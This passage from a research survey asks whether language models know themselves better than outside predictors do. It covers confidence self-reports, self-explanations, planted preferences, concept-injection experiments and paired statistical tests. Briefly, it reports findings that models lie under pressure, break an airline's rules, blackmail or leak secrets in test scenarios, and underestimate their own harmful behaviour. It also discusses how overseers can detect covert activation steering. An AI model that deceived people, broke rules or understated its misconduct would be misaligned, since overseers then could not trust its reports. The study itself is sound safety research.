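Pooling several models makes a stronger outsider because their individual quirks largely cancel out. In the same example, a majority vote among five outsiders, based on whether each answered correctly itself, correctly predicts the target's success or failure on 89% of all questions, compared with 82% for one outsider. On questions where the target disagrees with one of the five, the vote is right 48% of the time.

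Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested a pool of this kind against self-reports. They asked 20 models to say yes or no to whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. For seven model-benchmark pairs, they also asked the target 20 times at temperature 1 and used its share of yes answers as its confidence. They compared this confidence with the average of all the models' single answers.

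The pool predicted the target's correctness better than the target's self-report did in six of the seven cases. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the pool's AUC was 0.750 and the self-report's was 0.622. The exception was GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where the pool scored 0.630 and the self-report 0.632. Both methods used about the same number of calls, so the pool's lead doesn't come from making more of them. But the sizes of many of the models are secret, so the two methods may have used different amounts of compute.

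Moran and Whiting also used disagreements fairly by checking, for each pair of models, whether the one more confident on a question was also more likely to get it right. This comparison cancels out difficulty that the two models share and counts each model's confidence only towards its own result. The average relation was 0.037 for general knowledge and 0.025 for olympiad mathematics, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Among models of similar accuracy, this small relation disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

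The exception on MATH came from models trained to reason in writing. When asked whether they could solve a problem, they often solved it before answering. Their confidence was informative when the other model hadn't done the same, but the relation was no longer significant when both were reasoning models. The fair baseline for this kind of self-report is to run the target on the problem.

These results concern what models report, while Ashuach and colleagues studied what a probe can read from their hidden states. Both sets of results could be right if hidden states contain a little information about a model's own success that the model doesn't use when asked. Moran and Whiting found that models' written reasoning also contains information that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. On legal questions, Gemini Flash's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.474, slightly worse than chance. A simple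 classifier that used features of the question and counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in the model's reasoning about its confidence reached 0.788. Unlike the self-report, the classifier was trained on labelled examples, but it takes negligible compute to run.

Calling 20 models per question would exceed the compute limit for a single self-report. The general predictor that Xiao and colleagues trained suggests a way to get much of the benefit from one model. An experimenter could train a model unrelated to the target on the records of the target and many other models, hide the answers, and compare this predictor with a target trained to predict itself. The experimenter should test both on the full test set and on the questions where the target disagrees with a model left out of the records. If the predictor and the target are the same size, each needs one pass per question.

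## Comparing self-explanations with outside explanations

Anyone can check a confidence estimate by grading the answer, but no such direct check exists for an explanation. If a model predicts that an employee will soon quit and gives her short time at the company as the reason, nobody can look up whether that was the real reason. Researchers can instead test whether the explanation helps someone else guess the model's prediction for a slightly different employee.

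Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* In their example, a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" Chen and colleagues found that explanations often led to wrong expectations, and that how plausible an explanation sounded did not correlate with how well it predicted the model's answers.

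### Measuring what an explanation adds

A reader may also predict correctly from what they already know about the world, without using the explanation. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) points out that this is hard to prevent.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found the same problem when language models do the predicting. They asked models to predict how a small classifier had labelled texts, and chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. Always giving the true label would score 50%. On several datasets, models given only the task and the label names scored over 70%, so their predictions must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's wrong labels. Adding explanations improved the predictions only a little. When the researchers replaced the label names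 with codes such as "Class_1", the best "explanation" revealed which code meant "surgeon" but contained nothing about how the classifier worked.

The usual remedy is to have the predictor guess twice, without the explanation and then with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible, and call the result normalized simulatability gain:

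$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.78, the gain is 0.08/0.30, or about 0.27. The same increase would give a gain of 0.80 if accuracy had started at 0.90. A negative value means the explanation made the predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 target models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions. Six of their seven datasets contain profiles of people, such as heart patients or bank customers, and the two profiles in a pair differ in one or two features. The seventh contains dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five models acted as predictors, and four of them were also targets. For every target, the explanations raised the predictors' average accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalized gains ranged from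 11% to 37%.

Some of this gain may have little to do with the target's reasons, because almost any text defending the first answer might make predictors less inclined to expect a change. When the target gave the same answer to both questions, predictors wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one.

Mayne and colleagues do not report the accuracy of always guessing "no change", which takes no computation. Always guessing this way might have been the best method for the smallest target, Qwen3-0.6B, which almost always chose the same option throughout a dataset. The predictors that read its explanations were right only 69.5% of the time.

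### Swapping in another model's explanation

To test whether it matters who wrote the explanation, Mayne and colleagues replaced the target's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman in an entry-level sales job would soon leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short tenure, and Claude on her low salary and junior position, given her age and degree. In the second profile, she had a longer tenure and a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors predicted each model's new answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

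Few cases are this clear. The table gives the normalized gains by family, using the top models in each.

| Target family | Own explanation | Outside explanation | Self-advantage | Outside gain as a share of own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points | 93% |
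| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points | 92% |

Every model family has a self-advantage, and all five 95% intervals lie above zero. Even the Gemma models, which have at most 27 billion parameters, explained themselves better than outside models that included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did. But the advantages are small, equivalent to about 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. About nine-tenths of the gain from an explanation remained when a different model had written it, so most of the headline gains of 11% to 37% did not come from self-knowledge.

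### Length, reasoning and computation

Mayne and colleagues do not report matching the target's explanation and its replacement for length, reasoning or computation. Length could matter because a longer explanation can mention more features. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) examines the tradeoff between concise and comprehensive explanations across 75 models, along with ways to game the tests.

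If GPT-5 models wrote the longest explanations, for example, that could account for part of their 4.3-point lead, but not easily for a lead in all five families. GPT-5's explanations also served as replacements for the other families' explanations, and their length would shrink those families' leads. Averaging over the families roughly cancels such differences, much as swapping roles did for Llama and GPT-4o, and gives a self-advantage of 2.8 points.

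Averaging also reduces the effect of an inconsistency in the choice of predictors. According to the formulas in the appendix, the researchers excluded predictors from the same family as the model that wrote the explanation, so the two conditions used different mixes of predictors. Since some predictors are much more accurate than others, this could shift the figures for Qwen and Gemini by about four points in opposite directions. Claude's figure should hardly change, because none of the predictors is a Claude model.

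Extra reasoning doesn't seem to explain the self-advantage either. In a separate test, Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at four levels of reasoning. The average of the two models' self-advantages was between 5.6 and 6.2 points at every level, including with reasoning turned off. More text did not help in itself. The Qwen models' explanations to the user improved predictions more than their raw reasoning did, although the explanations averaged 135 words and the reasoning 722.

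Nobody outside the companies that make GPT-5, Claude and Gemini can count the operations these models perform. Even so, extra computation is unlikely to explain the Gemma models' lead, because they are fairly small and do no separate reasoning before they answer, whereas many of the outside models did.

A third party would predict the target's answer to the second question better by running the target on it than by using any of these explanations. Mayne and colleagues sampled two targets repeatedly and calculated the gain from always guessing the target's most common answer. The gain was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma-3-27B, compared with 36% and 35% from the models' own explanations. These figures imply that a single new run would match the recorded answer at least 88% of the time for Qwen and about 95% for Gemma. Predictors with explanations were right about 81% of the time for both.

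Running the target would usually also take less computation than using its explanation, because the target has to write the explanation and a predictor then has to read it along with both profiles. The explanation saves computation only if it already exists and the target would need to reason at length about the new case.

### Giving the outsider a record of behaviour

The outside models in this experiment were a weak baseline because each explained its own answer, not the target's. The researchers used an outside model's explanation when its answer matched the target's. Claude had no evidence that GPT-5.2 gave weight to tenure, but a model given fifty of GPT-5.2's earlier predictions might have detected this pattern. The experiment therefore can't establish Mayne and colleagues' conclusion that self-explanations contain information nobody could derive from the target's inputs and outputs,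 since the outside models never studied a record of the target's behaviour.

They also excluded explainers from the target's own family. When Li and colleagues trained models to describe internal features, close relatives did as well as the target, and the same might be true here. An experimenter could test this by using Qwen3-14B's explanations to predict Qwen3-32B.

Blandfort and Pawar did give an outsider a record of the target's behaviour, although they asked about broad tendencies rather than the reasons for a single answer. Among other things, their tests measured how often models discriminated between applicants, gave in to users, lied under pressure or broke an airline's rules while acting as its booking agent. The targets were six small to mid-sized models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), which they ran with and without reasoning.

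Each test has 7 to 33 conditions, such as the subject of an exam question. For each model and test, Blandfort and Pawar correlated the predicted rates with the measured ones to check whether the predictions were higher for conditions where the behaviour was more common. They then averaged the correlations.

Measurement error limits how high such a correlation can be. Suppose a model's true rates of giving in vary between subjects with a standard deviation of 0.10, and measuring each rate on 20 questions adds random error of the same size. Half of the variance in the measured rates is then noise, and even a perfect predictor of the true rates would correlate with the measured ones at only $\sqrt{0.5}$, about 0.71. Blandfort and Pawar call this limit the noise ceiling. They estimated it for every combination of model and test, and left out combinations with a ceiling below 0.71.

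Claude Sonnet 4 scored higher than the targets when reading the same records (+0.28 against +0.19), and it still scored higher when the scores were divided by the noise ceiling (medians of 0.34 and 0.23). When six of the models read one another's records, their predictions correlated at +0.24 for their own record and +0.25 for another model's. This comparison is close to compute-matched because the same models read prompts in the same format.

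The models had distinctive behaviour to know about. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that about 97% of the reliable variation in breaking the airline's rules was specific to the model, compared with only about 4% for exam accuracy, since most models do badly in the same subjects. On the airline test, the targets did better than Claude when reading the record (+0.15 against −0.12), but this is weak evidence of self-knowledge because there were only seven conditions per model.

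Blandfort and Pawar also tried running the targets in invented situations. GPT-5.5 wrote 25 scenarios for each condition from a short description, the target went through each scenario twice, and another model graded its behaviour. This method used the most compute of any they tested but reached only +0.14 on average. It did better on a set of scenarios in which models could blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die, reaching +0.56 compared with +0.19 for asking the model directly.

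Oddly, the correlation on those scenarios fell to +0.27 when GPT-5.5 could see the originals. Blandfort and Pawar found that the model copied their format, an inbox full of emails, but rarely recreated the pressure that made models misbehave. Running the target model is therefore a strong baseline when the experimenter can use the real question, but a mock-up may leave out whatever causes the behaviour.

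### Why both results can hold

In the first experiment, the model explains the answer it has just given about one employee, and a predictor applies that explanation to an almost identical employee. In the second, the model summarises its behaviour across many situations. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations of Qwen3-32B's answers became less useful as the researchers changed more features of the profile, so a model's reasons for one answer may reveal little about its broad tendencies.

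The results are also more similar than they look. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves correlated at +0.27 with their own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour. Both experiments therefore suggest that most of what models say about themselves is knowledge that other models share.

Working through a concrete case may also reveal something about a model without any self-examination. Blandfort and Pawar showed models exam questions and asked them to predict how well another named model would do. The predictions correlated at +0.21 with the named model's accuracy and at +0.28 with the predicting model's own accuracy. Each model apparently started to answer the questions as it read them, and this affected its prediction whichever model the prediction was about. This explanation remains a hypothesis, because the figures come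 from the data they used for tuning and the self-advantage on this test almost vanished on new data.

An explanation could be informative in much the same way. When GPT-5.2 writes that short tenure is the strongest sign that someone will quit, it expresses a belief about employees. That belief presumably affects its predictions, so a reader who learns of it can better predict GPT-5.2's answers, even if GPT-5.2 never examined how it reached its own answer. Similarly, knowing a doctor's views on what causes heart disease would help you predict their diagnoses.

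The explanation may also have shaped the answer. Mayne and colleagues randomly varied whether the target wrote its explanation before or after its answer, but they do not report results separately for each order. When the explanation comes first, the target reads it while choosing an answer, so the two are likely to agree. But the target answers the second question without seeing that explanation. The explanation therefore helps predict the second answer only to the extent that the target reasons similarly about similar people, which makes it a sample of the target's behaviour.

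*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared explanations written after an answer with step-by-step reasoning written before it. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini had to guess each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The explanations raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 2.8 to 4.5 points, while the step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18 to 24 points.

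Although the reasoning was more informative, most of its benefit probably came from information about the passage rather than from the reasoning shaping the answer. Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 24.0 points when it was predicting Llama, and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting the other two models, whose answers Llama's reasoning can't have shaped. In one example, the reasoning includes the fact that the passage never mentions the Office of Eastern Medicine, which is almost enough to answer a question about when that office was founded.

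A control would help separate the target's beliefs about the world from its self-knowledge. In a new conversation, with no decision to explain, the experimenter could ask the target what makes employees quit and give the reply to the predictors. If the reply helped them as much as the target's explanation of its own answer, they would need only the target's opinions about employees. The experimenter should also match the length of the reply to that of the explanation, and try explanations from an outsider that has read the target's past answers.

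This account would also explain why self-explanations do worst on moral questions, where a model may endorse a principle it doesn't follow. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car crash and kill the four men inside rather than swerve into four women crossing on a red light. It explained that a car should generally stay on course. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Across the self-driving dilemmas, the self-advantage was only 0.9 points, and Gemma-3-12B's explanations made predictions worse, with a normalized gain of −30%. An overseer should be especially careful with moral questions, since Blandfort and Pawar also found that models underestimate their own harmful behaviour.

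## Testing reports of facts planted by the experimenter

A model's explanations are hard to use as evidence of self-knowledge because they often express opinions that other models share. An experimenter can avoid this problem by planting a fact in the model that nobody could guess from general knowledge, and then asking the model about it. Researchers have obtained accurate self-reports both after planting lasting preferences through training and after changing a model's hidden states for one conversation. Whether such reports show privileged access depends on what a third party may see and how much computation it needs to find the planted fact.

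### Preferences planted by training

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The researchers gave each character five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options, such as a condo's ceiling height. The character always prefers the option with the higher weighted sum. Macbeth is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so common sense doesn't help in guessing the weights. The training data contained 50 choices per character, but never the weights.

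To measure what the models had learned, Plunkett and colleagues had them make 50 new choices per character, then used logistic regression to estimate each attribute's weight, or how much it affected the choices. These measured weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, where the models could not see their earlier choices, the researchers asked for the weights ten times per character and averaged the answers. These averaged reports correlated with the measured weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

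Without this training, the original models scored only 0.10 and −0.01 on the same prompts. They are a compute-matched baseline because they are the same size and process the same text. The trained models' reports must therefore draw on something those models learned from the choices.

Fine-tuning on 50 examples of correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters left out of those examples. For GPT-4o, it also raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 on preferences that nobody had planted, such as what Jean Valjean would look for in a cereal. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because another model could also guess what Jean Valjean would want. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini could have served as each other's outside baseline on these questions.

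### How many choices an outsider needs

A third party can infer the planted weights from the model's choices, as Plunkett and colleagues did. By a rough count of their prompts, a choice takes about 180 tokens and a report takes about 270, because the report's instructions and answer are longer. Ten reports therefore take about as much computation as 15 choices.

Suppose the model applies its weights consistently. For each choice, the third party subtracts the rejected option's attributes from the chosen option's, and it adds up the differences. With $n$ attributes and $k$ choices between random options, the totals correlate with the true weights at roughly

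$$r_k \approx \sqrt{\frac{k}{k + \pi n/2 - 1}}.$$

With five attributes and weights measured from 50 choices, even a perfect report would correlate with the measured weights at only about 0.94. The third party's expected correlations in the table are multiplied by the same factor.

| Source of the estimate | Tokens | Correlation with measured weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 choice | 180 | 0.33 |
| 4 choices | 720 | 0.57 |
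| 15 choices | 2,700 | 0.78 |
| 10 reports, GPT-4o | 2,700 | 0.54 |
| 10 reports, GPT-4o trained to report | 2,700 | 0.74 |

With equal computation, the third party is much more accurate than the untrained reports and slightly more accurate than the trained ones. The result reverses if a single report is nearly as accurate as the average of ten, because the third party gets only one choice for the computation that one report uses.

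The third party can do better by choosing its own questions. If two condos differ only in ceiling height, the model's choice shows whether it prefers high or low ceilings. Five such choices give the sign of every weight. The signs alone correlate at 0.87 with weights spread evenly between −100 and 100, and at about 0.81 with the measured weights. The five choices take about as much computation as three reports, so the self-report shows privileged access only if it needs very few prompts.

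An outsider who has the training data doesn't need to run the model. A regression on Macbeth's 50 training choices would recover the planted weights at about 0.94, and GPT-4o's measured weights at about 0.79. Binder and colleagues define introspection relative to an outsider who has the target's training data, so GPT-4o's reports would probably not count as introspection under their definition.

These calculations assume that the outsider knows which five attributes matter. In ordinary use, a self-report might include a factor that nobody thought to put in the regression. Plunkett and colleagues' prompts listed the attributes, so their experiment doesn't test whether self-reports have this advantage.

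### When the reports become accurate

Plunkett and colleagues leave open how the models produce their reports. Learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught the model to describe Macbeth's preferences, without it inspecting its own decisions. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters on the same kind of choices and looked for the mechanism.

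Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the 32-billion-parameter model learned to report its planted preferences, and it did so late. After 1,000 training steps, its measured weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the measured weights at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never been trained to report. An experimenter who tested it only after 1,000 steps would have wrongly concluded that this kind of training doesn't produce accurate reports.

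Atkinson and colleagues switched off the trained changes layer by layer and found that the accurate version relied on changes five or six layers earlier. They suggest that a model can put its preferences into words only if it stores them early enough for its existing language machinery to use them. A further experiment supports this idea, in which a 14-billion-parameter model that reported poorly after ordinary training did much better when the researchers trained only its first 10 to 20 layers.

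They then compared 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair were trained on the same character, but one reported accurately and the other did not. The trained changes that mattered for choosing were more similar to those that mattered for reporting in the accurate reporters, where similarity averaged 0.34, than in the inaccurate ones, where it averaged 0.08. This suggests that choices and accurate reports often draw on the same stored preferences, although the two groups' scores overlap too much to classify a single model.

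The accurate reports still have no clear advantage at equal computation. Atkinson and colleagues averaged 24 reports per character, while their regression used 16 choices and the probabilities the model gave each option. The regression's weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.92. If its errors are random, a second regression on 16 new choices should produce weights that correlate with the first set at 0.85 (0.92 squared) or higher. The reports correlated with that first set at 0.83 and took more than twice as much computation.

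### Injecting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey planted facts directly in the hidden states of Claude models. To represent "bread", he recorded a model's hidden state after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a "thought", added a multiple of this vector to its hidden states at one layer, and asked whether it detected a thought and what the thought was about.

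A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected an injected concept, named the concept, and reported the detection before using the word. Without this last condition, the model could have succeeded by inferring the concept from its own text, as any reader could. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the experiment, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported one.

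Many failures show that a vector can affect a model's output without the model detecting it. When "ocean" was injected, one model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Stronger injections often made the responses incoherent.

An injection might also make the model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often. But counting answers can miss a large shift when yes starts out very unlikely. If the log odds of yes rise from −10 to −6, its probability rises from 0.005% to 0.25%, and the answer is still no. An equal shift from −2 to 2 would raise the probability from 12% to 88%.

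*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) checked the probabilities of "yes" and "no" answers in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. On unrelated questions, the injections generally made "no" more likely relative to "yes", which is good evidence against a general tendency to say "yes".

Questions more like the original gave less reassuring results. At one setting, Qwen with an injected thought claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, but at many other layers it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

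Lederman and Mahowald originally took the gap between the two kinds of report, which appeared at some layers, as evidence of direct access. But their questions about another model had used a much longer prompt than their questions to Qwen about itself. They lost confidence in their interpretation after a follow-up test in which they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt, and it reported few injections too.

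### What the models detect

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is wrong but can't identify what it is. Across 821 concepts, Qwen detected up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, but named at most 14% of the concepts correctly. "Apple" made up 75% of its wrong guesses. When the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, it detected about as many injections, but at the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. The correct names therefore seem to come largely from the vector pushing the model towards the word as it writes. A reader can notice that effect too, so naming the concept is weaker evidence of privileged access than detecting the injection.

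Singh and colleagues tested whether the models detect injections in particular or anything unusual. In a "gaslight" condition, they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but left its hidden states unchanged. Gemma-3-27B reported an injection on 48.5% of these trials, on only 10.9% of trials with a real injection, and on none of the trials with neither.

The false reports are partly a product of the question, because the model could not answer that the prompt was responsible. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, prompt manipulation, and told the model to expect each kind of trial a third of the time. With one wording of the question, Llama-3.1-70B reported an injection on 40% of trials with a real injection and 17% of the gaslight trials. It could therefore distinguish the two somewhat, but it attributed almost as many real injections to prompt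 manipulation as it identified correctly.

A third party who reads only the prompt would do better on this test than Llama, whose accuracy averaged 45% over the three kinds of trial. The third party would identify every gaslight trial from the text and could guess between the other two options, for an average of 67%. A keyword search could do the same with almost no computation. Llama's answers contain some information that isn't in the prompt, but Llama failed to use the obvious information in the prompt.

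Lindsey's results on a related task were more favourable. He injected a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence, then asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to name the word it was thinking about. All the models did well above chance, so they could to some extent distinguish the injected concept from the text.

Evidence from inside a network also suggests that detection is more than a bias towards answering yes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced detection in Gemma-3-27B. By default, features in the later layers make the answer no more likely. An injection activates features in earlier layers that respond to many kinds of disturbance, and these earlier features suppress the later ones. The model names the injected concept through separate mechanisms, mostly in later layers.

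Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, formed a vector from the difference between the two concepts in each pair, and injected that vector and its opposite. Both triggered detection in 23% of the pairs, which could not happen if detection depended on a single "yes" direction.

Their results also suggest that standard tests underestimate what models can report. Gemma detected 10.8% of injections by default. Removing the direction in its hidden states associated with refusing requests raised detection to 63.8% and false reports from 0% to 7.3%. Training a single added vector improved detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts without increasing false reports.

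### How access decides the verdict

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, compared self-reports with several baselines. He altered hidden states in open models with up to 15 billion parameters while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, and asked the models whether their computation had changed. He paired each of these runs with an otherwise identical sham run in which nothing was altered. In the largest experiment, with two 7-billion-parameter models and 11,216 pairs, the reports had an AUC of about 0.5007, which is essentially the same as guessing.

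This figure is less informative than the number of pairs suggests. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer on every trial that could be scored, so its AUC had to be 0.5. Its stated confidence, however, differed between altered and sham runs, with an AUC of 0.647. Many answers were also unreadable, and counting them as no evidence of a change turned the small advantage into a disadvantage about 30 times as large.

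The result also doesn't refute Lindsey's, because Ferrara used small models and alterations that didn't represent concepts. In Lindsey's experiments, even Opus 4.1 detected only 9 of 100 random vectors, though they were injected at a higher strength than concept vectors needed.

Ferrara's models failed to report alterations that were easy to detect in their activations. Linear probes on the altered layer distinguished altered from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B. Probes on layers 20 and 24 made no errors on 48 test cases in either model. After Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen to report such alterations, it was right on all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs in a test with new alterations.

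A third party that can read activations may not even need a trained probe. Suppose a hidden state normally has a length of 100, give or take 2, and the experimenter adds a vector of length 40 at right angles to it. Its length becomes

$$\sqrt{100^2 + 40^2} \approx 107.7.$$

A rule that reports an injection whenever the hidden state's length exceeds 104 would be right about 98% of the time, and would take as little computation as a linear probe on the same state. A subtler injection could evade this rule, but an outsider who also has the model's weights could still detect it by recomputing the hidden state from the prompt and subtracting it from the observed one, which leaves exactly the injected vector. Recomputing only the layers up to the injection takes less computation than the self-report.

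By contrast, a third party that sees only the prompt can do no better than chance in Lindsey's experiment, however much computation it uses, because the prompt is the same with and without an injection. The self-reports therefore show privileged access relative to this third party, but not relative to one that can read activations. They don't meet Song and colleagues' definition, which allows the third party to use probes.

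The reports could still be useful to someone without access to the activations, such as a customer who suspects that a provider is secretly steering a model. Suppose the customer puts the chance of this at 50% and the model is as reliable as Opus 4.1 at its best setting. Opus 4.1 made no false reports in 100 trials, so its true false-report rate is probably below 3%. If the model reports an injection, the chance that there was one rises to at least 87%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to 44%, so the lack of a report is weak evidence that the provider isn't steering the model.

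### Representations about representations

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense requires both privileged access and second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations, such as the fact that one of them has been altered. Privileged access alone is not sufficient, because everything a language model does depends on its hidden states. For example, a model uses its internal representation of a film review to judge whether the review is positive, but nobody calls this introspection.

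They illustrate the difference with a rule like the one above, in which a high-length hidden state directly makes a model more likely to write "my activations were altered". The sentence would usually be true, and the model's internal state would have caused it, but the mechanism would work like a smoke alarm, responding to the hidden state without needing to represent it as a hidden state. The circuit in Gemma is more elaborate, but it might still work this way.

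Lindsey has a similar requirement, which he calls metacognitive representation, and says that his experiments give only indirect evidence of it. He argues that a model injected with "bread" could say the word without registering that the thought is there, but must in some way register it to answer yes when asked whether it notices an unexpected thought. Singh and colleagues reply that a model could also answer yes because it is sensitive to anything unusual.

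Ferrara sets a weaker requirement. He rules out cases where the alteration only pushes the model towards certain words, but accepts any learned pathway by which one part of the network reads the state of another. Some philosophers would reject the strong requirement because they think people know their own minds by inference or by attending to the world. Singh and colleagues acknowledge these views and limit their argument to claims that a model has a dedicated ability to inspect its hidden states.

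Accuracy alone can't settle this disagreement, since an alarm and a genuine monitor can give identical reports. Singh and colleagues suggest separating the cue from the fact it indicates. If the model seems to rely on the length of its hidden states, the experimenter can inject a vector without changing the length, and change the length without injecting anything. The experimenter can also check whether the model uses the signal elsewhere, such as by answering more cautiously.

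An overseer who needs only a reliable warning can use an alarm, and should compare its accuracy and compute use with a probe's. The mechanism behind the reports matters when the overseer wants to rely on them in untested situations. For example, a model that responds only to the length of its hidden states will miss any alteration that leaves the length unchanged.

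## Measuring the gap and reporting it

Part of the difference between the self-report's score and the outsider's score is due to chance. To estimate how much, the experimenter should score both on the same items and keep the result for each item, not just the totals.

### Testing the paired difference

Suppose a self-report and an outsider each predict a target model's answers to 1,000 questions. The self-report is right 49% of the time and the outsider 46%.

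| | Outsider right | Outsider wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report right | 330 | 160 |
| Self-report wrong | 130 | 380 |

The 710 items on which both were right or both were wrong don't help to decide which is better. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use this fact to compare language models with cheaper versions of themselves, adapting a test that McNemar published in 1947. If two predictors are equally good, each should win about half of the items that only one of them got right. Here the self-report won 160 and the outsider 130, so

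$$z = \frac{160 - 130}{\sqrt{160 + 130}} \approx 1.76.$$

Two equally good predictors would differ by this much or more about 8% of the time. The 95% interval for the gap, in percentage points, is

$$3.0 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{100}{1000}\sqrt{290 - \frac{30^2}{1000}} \approx 3.0 \pm 3.3,$$

or −0.3 to +6.3. The experiment therefore doesn't show a self-advantage, because the true gap could be zero. It doesn't rule one out either, because the true gap could be 6 points.

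Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test because they only want to know whether a model got worse. A one-sided test would give the result above a p-value of about 4%, just under the usual 5% threshold. The experimenter should choose between a one-sided and a two-sided test before seeing the data, and readers should not trust a result much if it passes only one.

Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would give a wider interval, from −1.4 to +7.4. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired differences because they remove this extra uncertainty without requiring more data. A reviewer who has only the two percentages can't do the paired calculation, so researchers should publish all four counts. The counts also show whether the two sides get different items right. In this example at least one of them was right on 62% of the items, so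 an overseer might do better by combining them than by choosing one.

AUCs and correlations aren't counts of right answers, so they need a different method. The experimenter can draw 1,000 items at random from the test set, allowing repeats, calculate both scores on that sample and record the difference. After several thousand samples, the middle 95% of the differences is an approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap.

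Asking each question several times also reduces noise. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest gap the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. The experimenter must score each answer separately and then average the scores. Averaging the answers into one prediction, as Plunkett and colleagues did with reports of planted preferences, produces a better predictor that uses ten times the computation.

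The smallest gap that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 times the standard error. With 1,000 items and the disagreement above, that is 4.8 points, so the experiment was too small to reliably detect a 3-point advantage, which would have required about 2,500 items.

### Ruling out a gap of a stated size

A researcher who wants to conclude that there is no self-advantage needs an equivalence test. The researcher first fixes a margin, the largest gap too small to matter, and then tests whether the true gap lies inside it. At the 5% level, the gap passes if its whole 90% interval falls within the margin. The 90% interval in the example runs from +0.2 to +5.8, so the result would pass with a margin of 6 points and fail with a margin of 5.

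Researchers often don't state a numerical margin in advance. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Amogh Singh (2026) checked 16 published claims that a compressed model matches its original and found that none had one.

For privileged access, usually only one side of the margin matters, because the claim fails just as clearly if the outsider is better. Let $d$ be the share of items that only one side gets right and $m$ the margin. If the true gap is zero, the number of items that gives an 80% chance of ruling out a self-advantage of $m$ or more is

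$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\, d}{m^2}.$$

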